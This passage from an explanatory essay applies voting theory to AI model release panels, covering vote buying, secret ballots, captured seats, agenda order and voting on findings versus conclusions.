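| Quota | Cost if the buyer bribes only as many reviewers as the quota | Cost if the buyer bribes all seven |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |

These prices guarantee release even if reviewers settle on the pattern of voting most likely to prevent it. In general, Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that the cheapest plan is to bribe at least about 50 percent more members than the proposal needs, or everyone if the committee is too small for that. A lopsided vote can therefore be a sign of bribery. Under a quota of five, a 7–0 approval would be cheaper to buy than a 5–2 approval, even though it looks more reassuring.

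The buyer's plan depends on members believing that others will accept. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, whose associates tried to bribe jurors. Judging from one witness's testimony, Hoffa tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the others.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that having members vote one after another makes a small committee more expensive to capture but a large one cheaper. A small release panel might benefit from voting this way, although early votes would also influence reviewers who were uncertain about the evidence.

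### Secret ballots

Both kinds of bribery require the buyer to see how reviewers voted. A buyer who can see only whether the company released the model can't make the cheap offer. The buyer can still promise to pay reviewers if the model is released, but in the earlier example, each of five reviewers would need more than $100,000. Keeping votes secret therefore raises the price from $7 to more than $500,000.

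This kind of payment can still work when nobody watches how the reviewers vote. Once the promised amount is large enough, the five reviewers themselves want the model released, so they vote to approve it. The payment gives them a private stake in release, as a shareholding would.

Secrecy also has a drawback. Under an open vote, a reviewer who approves a model with an obvious fault may have to explain why, and Dal Bó shows that fear of this can protect a committee. In Dal Bó's model, secrecy works better when members mainly care about the outcome, and publicity when they mainly care about how others will see their vote. Dal Bó uses this to explain why general elections are secret but votes in legislatures are often public. In 2004, the European Central Bank voted in secret, while the Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve voted publicly.

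A release panel may include both an outside professor, who might be more careful in public to protect a reputation, and an employee, who might be more willing to object if the company couldn't find out. One compromise would be to give the individual votes to a regulator who could question reviewers but not reveal the votes to the company. Delaying publication of the votes wouldn't stop someone buying votes who was willing to pay later.

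On such a small panel, publishing the tally can reveal every reviewer's vote, as it would if the result were 7–0. Publishing only whether the release was approved avoids this, but reviewers then have to trust whoever counted the votes. A teller with no connection to the developer would make that trust more reasonable. Whichever is published, a reviewer who can photograph a ballot can prove to a buyer how they voted.

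### Trading votes on different models

Reviewers can offer each other votes as well as money. Suppose the panel of seven votes on two models, A and B, and each needs five approvals for release. Three reviewers want to release both and two want to hold both. Reviewer X strongly wants A released but has mild doubts about B, while reviewer Y strongly wants B released but has mild doubts about A. If everyone votes truthfully, each model gets four approvals and the company holds both. If X and Y agree to approve both, each model gets five and the company releases both.

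X and Y each gain more from the model they care about than they lose on the other. This doesn't contradict the result about weak group strategy-proofness, because the two votes together have four possible outcomes instead of two. A pair of reviewers can gain by misreporting on both votes, even though a reviewer acting alone can't manipulate either one.

Economists have long seen some merit in such deals. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (2017) describes the argument that majority rule lets an almost indifferent majority defeat a minority that cares intensely. If people could buy and sell votes, those who cared more could gain influence and compensate the others. *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* (2023) studies committee members who promise one another transfers that depend on the result, while keeping control of their own votes. The transfers can be money, favours or future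 support.

This argument is much weaker for a release panel. The gains to X and Y leave out the two reviewers who wanted to hold both models and everyone outside the panel who would bear the risk. A reviewer may also feel strongly because of a large shareholding, in which case trading gives more influence to the reviewers with the greatest conflicts of interest. An alarmed reviewer could use a trade to hold a dangerous model, but only by helping to release another that they thought should be held.

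Drawing a new panel for each model would make trades harder, since X could rarely count on Y being there to return the favour. Secret ballots would also make them harder, because neither reviewer could check how the other had voted. But X would still have reason to suspect Y if A were held after Y had promised the fifth approval.

### Control through appointments

Someone who appoints reviewers may not need to bribe any of them. If two members of a seven-person panel will always approve, a quota of five requires only three more approvals, which is a simple majority of the other five reviewers.

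Suppose those reviewers have independent evidence that is right 80 percent of the time and vote according to it. An unsafe model then gets three or more approvals from five reviewers with probability

10(0.2³)(0.8²) + 5(0.2⁴)(0.8) + 0.2⁵ = 0.058.

Two captured seats therefore raise the chance of releasing an unsafe model from 0.5 percent to 5.8 percent, about twelve times as high. The next table gives the chances for other numbers of captured seats and for a quota of six.

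| Seats that always approve | Unsafe models released, quota of 5 | Safe models released, quota of 5 | Unsafe models released, quota of 6 | Safe models released, quota of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 85% | 0.04% | 58% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 90% | 0.2% | 66% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 94% | 0.7% | 74% |
| 3 | 18% | 97% | 2.7% | 82% |
| 4 | 49% | 99% | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 36% | 96% |

With two captured seats, raising the quota to six lowers the risk to 0.7 percent, close to its original level, but the company releases only 74 percent of safe models. Honest reviewers who know about the capture might also become stricter. Under a quota of five, a model could be released with three clear results and two warnings among the honest reviewers. If safe and unsafe models are equally common, a model with those results is only 80 percent likely to be safe. A reviewer who required 90 percent confidence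 would therefore have reason to object even if their own result was clear.

Whether the company should choose the higher quota in advance depends on how likely capture is. If no seats are captured, a quota of six needlessly holds back many safe models. Suppose again that safe and unsafe models are equally common, and that wrongly releasing a model is nine times as bad as wrongly holding one. A quota of six then does better than a quota of five only if the chance that two seats are captured is above about 48 percent. A company that thought wrongful release was much more than nine times as bad would want a quota of six anyway. For other companies, working to make appointments fair is probably better than raising the quota to make up for unfair ones.

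Capture can also block releases. If a competitor or a committed opponent of AI fills two seats with people who always object, the other five reviewers must all approve before the company can release anything. Only 33 percent of safe models would then get through, and none would if three seats were filled this way.

The power to remove reviewers matters as much as the power to choose them. A company that replaced people after they objected could start with a balanced panel and end up with a compliant one, without asking anyone how they planned to vote. Fixed terms without reappointment would make this harder. Splitting the appointments among several bodies would also help, if no single body chose enough reviewers to decide the outcome.

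### One interest with several seats

Reviewers who share an employer or a funder may vote the same way even if nobody has told them to approve. An anonymous rule counts each of their votes separately, although those votes may represent only one opinion.

This makes the panel less accurate even when the shared opinion is honest. Suppose two seats always follow the same set of tests, which is right 80 percent of the time, and the other five reviewers have independent evidence. With an unsafe model, the tests mislead the pair 20 percent of the time, and three approvals from the other five are then enough. Otherwise all five must be wrong. The chance of release is

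0.2 × 5.79% + 0.8 × 0.03% = 1.2%.

That is two and a half times the risk when all seven reviewers vote independently, and the chance of releasing a safe model also falls, from 85 to 82 percent. If three seats vote together, they can block any release, and the panel releases 3.6 percent of unsafe models and 78 percent of safe ones.

If a release needs five of seven votes, a company could limit each interest to two seats so that none could block a release alone. To enforce the limit, it would need to know who employs and funds each reviewer, including through parent companies and consulting contracts. Two interests voting together would still have four votes, enough to block a release but one short of approving it.

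### Voting under several identities

Opening the panel to any qualified evaluator would make this problem worse, because a firm could register several subsidiaries and vote through all of them. Fioravanti and Massó (2023), in *False-name-proof and Strategy-proof Voting Rules under Separable Preferences*, ask which rules would give voters no reason to do this.

When a group can choose any subset of a list of objects, such as which of several models to release, only two quotas resist both misreporting and duplicate votes. One approves an object if at least one person votes for it, and the other requires everyone's vote.

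A single vote between release and hold shows why. Suppose an open panel has seven voters and a quota of five. If four approve, the model is held. One of the four could add a duplicate approval, making five approvals out of eight. To remove the incentive to do so, the rule must still hold the model, so the quota for eight voters must be at least six. Now suppose five of the original seven approve and two object. One objector could add a duplicate objection, which also makes five approvals out of eight. Here the rule must still release the model, so the quota for eight can be at most five, and no quota meets both requirements.

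The contradiction disappears if one approval is enough or if everyone must approve. In the first case, every approver gets a release, and adding objections changes nothing. Requiring unanimity likewise gives every objector a hold, which extra approvals cannot overturn. The median has the same weakness as intermediate quotas because, as Fioravanti and Massó point out, the voter with the lowest favourite position can pull it down by voting several times.

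Their theorem assumes that the number of voters can vary, that nobody is indifferent, and that every combination of objects is a possible result for every set of voters. It also assumes that preferences are separable, which means that whether a voter wants a particular model released doesn't depend on what happens to the other models. Anonymity follows from the other conditions, so the theorem doesn't need to assume it. The list of rules is the same whether a voter's extra votes must copy the voter's own or can differ from it.

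Separability would fail if, for example, a reviewer thought that two models were each safe alone but that attackers could combine them. Bonifacio and Fioravanti consider rules that can select any combination of objects, treat the objects alike and use only each voter's favourite combination. They show that when voters may have any preferences over combinations, every such rule sometimes lets a voter gain by voting more than once or by staying away.

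A fixed list of members avoids the choice between requiring one approval and requiring unanimity only if the company checks who controls each member as well as each member's name. If three votes are enough to block a release, a firm that owns three of the seven evaluators on the list can block it, even though every name is genuine.

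## More than two options, and separate votes on findings

AI companies often choose something between withholding a model and releasing it to everyone. In June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved. On the same day, the government let Anthropic give its Mythos 5 model to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). In September, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public and released it only in limited form (AFP, 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). A panel might also want to delay a release or add safeguards.

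A quota can't decide among three options on its own, and most ways of extending it give some reviewers a reason to misreport.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the central result in the 1970s. It applies to rules that always pick a single outcome, don't use chance, and let voters rank the options in any order. If such a rule can produce three or more outcomes, either it is manipulable or one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among those outcomes always wins.

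Plurality voting shows the problem. Each reviewer names one option, and the option with the most votes wins. Suppose seven reviewers choose among hold, limited release and full release, and ties go to the more cautious option.

| Number of reviewers | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | full | limited | hold |
| 2 | limited | hold | full |
| 2 | hold | limited | full |

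If everyone votes truthfully, full release wins with three votes, although four of the seven reviewers like it least. One of the two reviewers who want a hold can prevent this by voting for limited release, which that reviewer prefers to full release. Limited and full release then tie at three votes each, and limited release wins the tie-break.

This tactic can also fail, because the two reviewers who want limited release might reason the same way and switch to hold. If both pairs switch, full release still wins with three votes, against two each for limited release and hold.

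Barberà's *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives* offers a useful way to analyze such cases. Once the other reviewers have voted, a reviewer has a menu of the outcomes that their possible reports would produce. A rule is non-manipulable if a truthful report always gets the reviewer the best outcome on the menu. In the example, a reviewer who wants a hold has only limited and full release on the menu. The reviewer prefers limited release, but a truthful vote leads to full release.

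Menus also help explain why no clever rule avoids the problem. Take a panel of two reviewers, X and Y, and a non-manipulable rule that can produce all three outcomes. The argument mainly uses two facts about such rules. The first is that if both reviewers put the same option first, it wins. The second is that Y's menu depends only on which option X puts first.

Suppose X puts full release first. Y's menu then includes full release, because Y could put it first too. If the menu also included hold but not limited release, the rule would be manipulable. Let X's true order be full, limited, hold, and let Y's be limited, hold, full. Y would get hold, the better of the two options on the menu. But X could get limited release by putting it first, since X and Y would then both rank it first, and X prefers limited release to hold.

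The same argument rules out any other menu with exactly two options. So the menu contains either full release alone, in which case X gets it whatever Y reports, or all three options, in which case Y decides. The rest of the proof shows that the same reviewer decides whichever option X puts first, and extends the result to larger panels.

### A ladder of quotas

The theorem assumes that reviewers might rank the options in any order. If some rankings never occur, better rules become available.

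In the best-known case, reviewers have single-peaked preferences, which means the options lie on a line and each reviewer likes them less the further they are from a favourite in either direction. Choosing the median favourite then gives no reviewer a reason to misreport. A reviewer who most wants limited release may rank hold and full release in either order, but one who most wants a hold must prefer limited release to full release.

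*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) showed that, with such preferences, no one can gain by misreporting under a family of median rules. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) describes the same rules in a form that suits a release panel better. Each reviewer names a favourite level of access, and the company chooses the highest level for which enough reviewers named that level or a higher one. The number required can rise with the level but can't fall.

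For example, a company might allow four levels of access: hold, a few trusted testers, approved customers, and everyone. On a panel of seven, it could require four votes to release the model to testers, five for approved customers, and six for everyone.

| Favourites: hold / testers / customers / everyone | Want at least testers (4 needed) | Want at least customers (5 needed) | Want everyone (6 needed) | Result |
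|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 0 / 0 / 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | hold |
| 3 / 0 / 0 / 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | testers |
| 1 / 1 / 2 / 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | customers |
| 0 / 1 / 0 / 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | everyone |

In the second row, the model goes to testers, although no reviewer named that level as a favourite. Tester access is a compromise between four reviewers who want everyone to have access and three who want nobody to have it.

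Misreporting doesn't help because each column of the table is a quota vote on whether to go at least that far. Suppose a reviewer's favourite is approved customers but the result is testers. The reviewer already counts towards both levels, so reporting full access instead would add support only for full access. Full access still couldn't pass, because it has no more supporters than approved customers, which fell short, and needs at least as many. Reporting a lower level only removes support. If the result is instead above the reviewer's favourite, the reviewer already counts against every level above that favourite, so a false report can't lower the result.

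The argument fails if a higher level needs fewer votes. Suppose limited release needed five votes and full release only four, and three reviewers wanted full release, one wanted limited release and three wanted a hold. Limited release would have four supporters and full release three, so the company would hold the model. The reviewer who wanted limited release could report full release instead, giving it the fourth vote it needs, and would gain if they preferred full release to a hold.

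Moulin's version adds imaginary voters, called phantoms, and takes the median of all the votes. For quotas of four, five and six, there are eight phantoms. Four vote for hold, one for testers, one for customers and two for everyone. The median is the eighth-lowest of the fifteen votes, and it always matches the ladder's result. A company would probably find the ladder easier to explain, because adding imaginary votes looks like ballot stuffing.

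The ladders are also a complete list of the anonymous, non-manipulable rules for single-peaked preferences in which reviewers report only their favourites. With seven reviewers and four levels, there are 165 ladders, of which 84 allow every level to be chosen. Jennings and colleagues show that under any of these 84, no level other than the one chosen would be better for one reviewer without being worse for another.

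A ladder can have any number of rungs. A company might ask each reviewer what percentage of its customers should get access, and require more support for wider access by choosing the highest percentage x such that at least x percent of reviewers want x or more. If the seven reviewers favour 0, 0, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 100 percent, the result is about 43 percent, because three of the seven, or about 43 percent, want at least that much.

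The mean of those answers is 40 percent, so this rule comes close to an average without rewarding exaggeration. Jennings and colleagues find that it does best among non-manipulable rules if every favourite is equally likely and reviewers' losses grow with the square of the distance between the outcome and their favourite. But the rule is too permissive for a dangerous model. If six reviewers want nobody to have access and one wants everyone to have it, about 14 percent of customers get the model.

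### When limited release is someone's last choice

The ladder depends on reviewers seeing limited release as a compromise. Some may think it is the worst of the three options, because it gives a powerful tool to a few firms or agencies and denies it to everyone else. This worry is easy to understand when a government approves the customers. O'Brien reported that OpenAI itself said of the June arrangement that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

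Suppose a panel of seven needs four votes for at least limited release and five for full release. One reviewer prefers full release most and limited release least. Of the other six, three vote for full release and three for a hold. If the reviewer votes truthfully, full release gets four votes, which is one too few, but those votes are enough for limited release. If the reviewer votes for a hold instead, only three reviewers vote for any release, and the company holds the model, which the reviewer prefers to limited release.

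A reviewer who most wants a hold can also gain by voting for full release. Suppose this reviewer again ranks limited release last, four of the others want full release, and two want a hold. A truthful vote for a hold leaves full release one vote short, so the model gets a limited release. A false vote for full release gives it the five votes it needs, and the reviewer gets their second choice instead of their last. The company would then count five reviewers in favour of full release, although one of them wanted a hold.

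With three options, the single-peaked assumption means that nobody ranks the middle option last. If some reviewers ranked limited release last but none ranked hold last, the company could put hold in the middle of the line. No ordering works if every option is some reviewer's last choice.

Economists call preferences single-dipped when each person has a least favourite point on the line and likes options more the further they are from it. Gallo notes that if everyone has such preferences, every non-manipulable rule has at most two possible outcomes. Gallo also cites proofs that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again in full if each voter may have any single-peaked or single-dipped preference. Gallo's own rules avoid this because everyone knows whether each voter's preferences are single-peaked or single-dipped, but a company is unlikely to know which reviewers object to limited release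 on principle.

The company might do better to change what limited release means. If access depended on published criteria that any hospital or bank could meet, and ended on a fixed date, fewer reviewers would see limited release as a way to concentrate power. The company could also ask, before setting the rule, whether anyone would rank limited release last. Reviewers might misreport this too, so it is better to ask before they know which model they will judge.

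### Separate votes on training, internal use and release

A panel may also have to make several decisions about the same model, such as whether to continue training it, let staff and automated agents use it, and release it. In *Voting by Committees*, Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991) studied rules that let a group choose any combination of items from a list. If preferences are separable, meaning that whether a voter wants one item never depends on the others, the non-manipulable rules are exactly those that decide each item separately. Under these rules, each item has its own list of groups whose approval is enough to choose it.

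In the anonymous version, every reviewer's vote counts equally and each decision has its own quota. A company could require four approvals for training, five for internal use and six for release. A reviewer with separable preferences would do best to vote truthfully on each, because the votes then work like three unrelated choices between two options.

But these decisions often affect one another. Suppose a company's security team can properly oversee only two of the three activities at once. All seven reviewers therefore want two of them to go ahead, and would rather have any two than all three. Two reviewers would most like to leave out training, two would leave out internal use, and three would leave out release. If each activity needs four approvals and everyone votes for their favourite pair, training and internal use get five each and release gets four, so all three go ahead, which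 every reviewer thinks is a mistake.

*Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) mentions earlier work on this "paradox of multiple elections", in which the winning combination can be one that no voter endorses. Here the paradox also gives reviewers a reason to misreport. A reviewer who most wants training and release can object to release, which then fails with three approvals. Training and internal use still go ahead, and that reviewer prefers this to all three going ahead.

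The company could put every combination on one ballot, but the ballot would then have eight options and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would apply again. The company could also hold the votes one after another and announce each result before the next vote.

### Who sets the order

Voting in sequence would prevent the overload in this example, but the order would decide which activity the company gives up. If reviewers vote for their favourite pair in the first two votes, both activities pass. By the last vote, reviewers know two activities are already going ahead, so all seven object to the third. A company could therefore put release first if it wants to release, or last if it wants a reason not to.

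The same thing can happen when the options are hold, limited release and full release and the panel compares them two at a time by majority vote. This time, two of the seven reviewers rank limited release last:

| Number of reviewers | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | hold | limited | full |
| 3 | limited | full | hold |
| 2 | full | hold | limited |

A majority prefers hold to limited release (4–3), limited release to full release (5–2), and full release to hold (5–2). Each option loses to one of the others, so whichever option enters last wins:

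| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| hold or limited | hold | hold or full | full |
| limited or full | limited | limited or hold | hold |
| hold or full | full | full or limited | limited |

A chair could defend any of these orders. Settling the form of a release before deciding whether to go ahead seems natural, and on this panel it leads to a hold. Asking whether a limited release is safe and then considering full release seems just as natural, and it leads to full release.

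Reviewers can respond by voting strategically. Under the order that ends in full release, one of the two reviewers who most want a hold could vote for limited release in the first round. Limited release would then win that round 4–3 and beat full release in the next, giving the reviewer their second choice instead of their last.

If preferences are single-peaked, the number of reviewers is odd and everyone votes truthfully, the voting order doesn't matter, because the median reviewer's favourite beats every other option in a majority vote. Otherwise, the company should fix the order in its written policy before anyone knows the test results, and someone other than the executive who wants the release should control it.

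### Decisions that constrain each other

Separate votes can produce decisions that can't be carried out together. Suppose a company must use a model internally before releasing it, and requires six approvals for internal use but only five for release. If five reviewers approve both and two object to both, the panel has approved the release but refused the internal use that must come first.

Rising quotas prevent this. If internal use needs five approvals and release needs six, and everyone who approves release also approves internal use, then release can't pass unless internal use does. The two votes form a ladder with internal use as the lower rung. Barberà describes a general theorem, proved with Jordi Massó and Alejandro Neme, on choices where some combinations are not feasible. When preferences are single-peaked over the feasible combinations, the non-manipulable rules that can produce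 every feasible combination are still ladders of this general type, with an extra condition that rules out infeasible results. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem follows as a special case.

Ladders also work on two scales at once, such as the level of access and the length of a delay. The company uses one ladder for each scale and combines the outcomes. The method requires that whenever one option lies between a reviewer's favourite and a second option on both scales, the reviewer prefers it to the second. Barberà credits this result to work with Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti.

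That condition is demanding. Suppose a reviewer's favourite option is to give approved customers access today, and the reviewer would also accept a release to everyone after a 30-day delay. A release to everyone today lies between these options, because it has the timing of the first and the access of the second. The condition therefore requires the reviewer to prefer it to the delayed release. But a reviewer who thinks wide access is safe only after further tests would prefer the delayed release, and could then gain from a false report under two separate ladders.

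### Voting on the findings

A panel could vote on the facts and let the decision follow from them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already reads separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, so it would be natural to ask reviewers about each. Suppose a company releases a model only if a panel finds both that the tests were adequate and that the safeguards suffice. Three reviewers hold these views:

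| Reviewer | Were the tests adequate? | Do the safeguards suffice? | Is release justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | yes | yes | yes |
| Y | yes | no | no |
| Z | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A majority accepts each finding, so the company releases the model. But two of the three reviewers think release is unjustified, and a direct vote would hold the model back. This is the doctrinal paradox, which the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager studied in courts with several judges. Dietrich and List call the vote on findings premise-based and the direct vote conclusion-based.

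Under premise-based voting, Z can get the hold they want by denying that the safeguards suffice, because only X then accepts that finding and it fails. Y could do the same by denying that the tests were adequate. A reviewer who believes release is unjustified and cares only about the decision never does worse by denying both findings.

A higher quota doesn't remove the paradox. On a panel of seven that needs five votes for each finding, three reviewers might accept both findings, two might doubt only the tests, and two might doubt only the safeguards. Each finding gets five votes and the model is released, although four of the seven believe it shouldn't be.

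When each finding needs six of the seven votes, both pass only if at most one reviewer doubts each, so at least five must accept both. That prevents the mismatch if everyone is honest, but it doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. If five reviewers accept both findings and the other two each doubt a different one, honest voting passes both findings with six votes, but either doubter can hold the model by also voting against the finding they accept.

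### What reviewers want the panel to find

Dietrich and List proved that a rule for combining such judgements is non-manipulable exactly when it has two properties. The panel's answer to each question must depend only on reviewers' answers to that question, and a reviewer's switch from no to yes must never change the panel's answer from yes to no. Premise-based voting lacks the first property, because the panel's answer on release depends on what reviewers said about tests and safeguards.

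They also proved an impossibility theorem for questions as closely linked as these. It covers rules that accept any consistent set of answers from each reviewer, always return a complete and consistent set, and let the votes settle each question either way. The only such rule that nobody can manipulate is one that always copies the same reviewer's answers. For votes about facts, this theorem is the counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

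The effect depends on what reviewers care about. Dietrich and List call people reason-oriented if they want the panel to agree with them about the findings, and outcome-oriented if they care only about the conclusion. Premise-based voting gives reason-oriented reviewers no incentive to misreport, because a scientist who wants the record to show that the tests were adequate gains nothing by denying it. Reason-oriented motives seem plausible when findings set precedents for later models, but a reviewer who expects a disaster would probably misreport a finding to prevent it.

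If every reviewer is outcome-oriented, the two procedures lead to the same decision. Reviewers who want a hold deny both findings, and those who want release accept both, so each finding gets as many votes as release would have had in a direct vote. Dietrich and List prove this for majority voting, and the same reasoning applies to a quota. A company that required six votes for each finding would therefore be holding a six-of-seven vote on release, and the findings it recorded would be misleading.

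Both motives assume that reviewers want the panel to agree with their own beliefs. Dietrich and List point out that they may not. An oil company owner might believe that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming, but want the group to deny it because taxes depend on the answer. A shareholder who believes a model is unsafe but wants it released has the same conflict under either procedure.

### Voting on the conclusion alone

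A direct vote on whether release is justified has both of the properties that Dietrich and List require. It avoids their impossibility theorem because the group doesn't decide the separate findings. But it also hides the reasons for the result. If Y and Z outvote X, the company learns that it can't release the model and doesn't learn whether it should run more tests or build better safeguards.

A company could also require five of seven votes before the panel accepts any statement, including the statement that release is unjustified, but the panel might then reach no conclusion. If three reviewers accepted both findings, two doubted only the first, and two doubted only the second, each finding would pass with five votes. Release would get three votes and its denial four, so neither would pass. The company would still need a default, and if it withheld the model, it would have to explain why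 it did so after its panel had accepted both findings.

Dietrich and List also show that majority voting on every question gives consistent answers and is non-manipulable if the reviewers can stand in a line so that, for each statement, those who accept it are all at one end. This might be possible on a panel whose members differ only in how sceptical they are, where anyone who doubts the tests also doubts the safeguards. The panel of X, Y and Z can't be lined up this way. X would have to stand in the middle to put those who accept each finding at one end, but X is also the only one who accepts release, and so would have to stand at an end.

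One argument for premise-based voting is accuracy. Suppose each of seven reviewers judges each finding correctly 80 percent of the time, all their errors are independent, and everyone votes honestly. The table compares a quota of five for each finding with a quota of five for the conclusion.

| State of the model | Released by votes on findings | Released by a vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
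| Tests adequate and safeguards sufficient | 73% | 51% |
| Only one of the two is true | 0.4% | 0.17% |

Separate votes on the findings let through many more models that deserve release, because a reviewer who wrongly doubts one finding still supports the other. They also let through more than twice as many models that fail one requirement. The better procedure depends on how much worse a dangerous release is than an unnecessary hold. The difference between the procedures disappears if reviewers vote on the findings only to get the release decision they want.

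For most panels, a binding vote on the conclusion seems safer than binding votes on the findings. The company can still ask each reviewer for written findings before the vote and publish them as non-binding. Y and Z could then hold the model without denying a finding they accept, and the developer would learn that one doubts the tests and the other doubts the safeguards.
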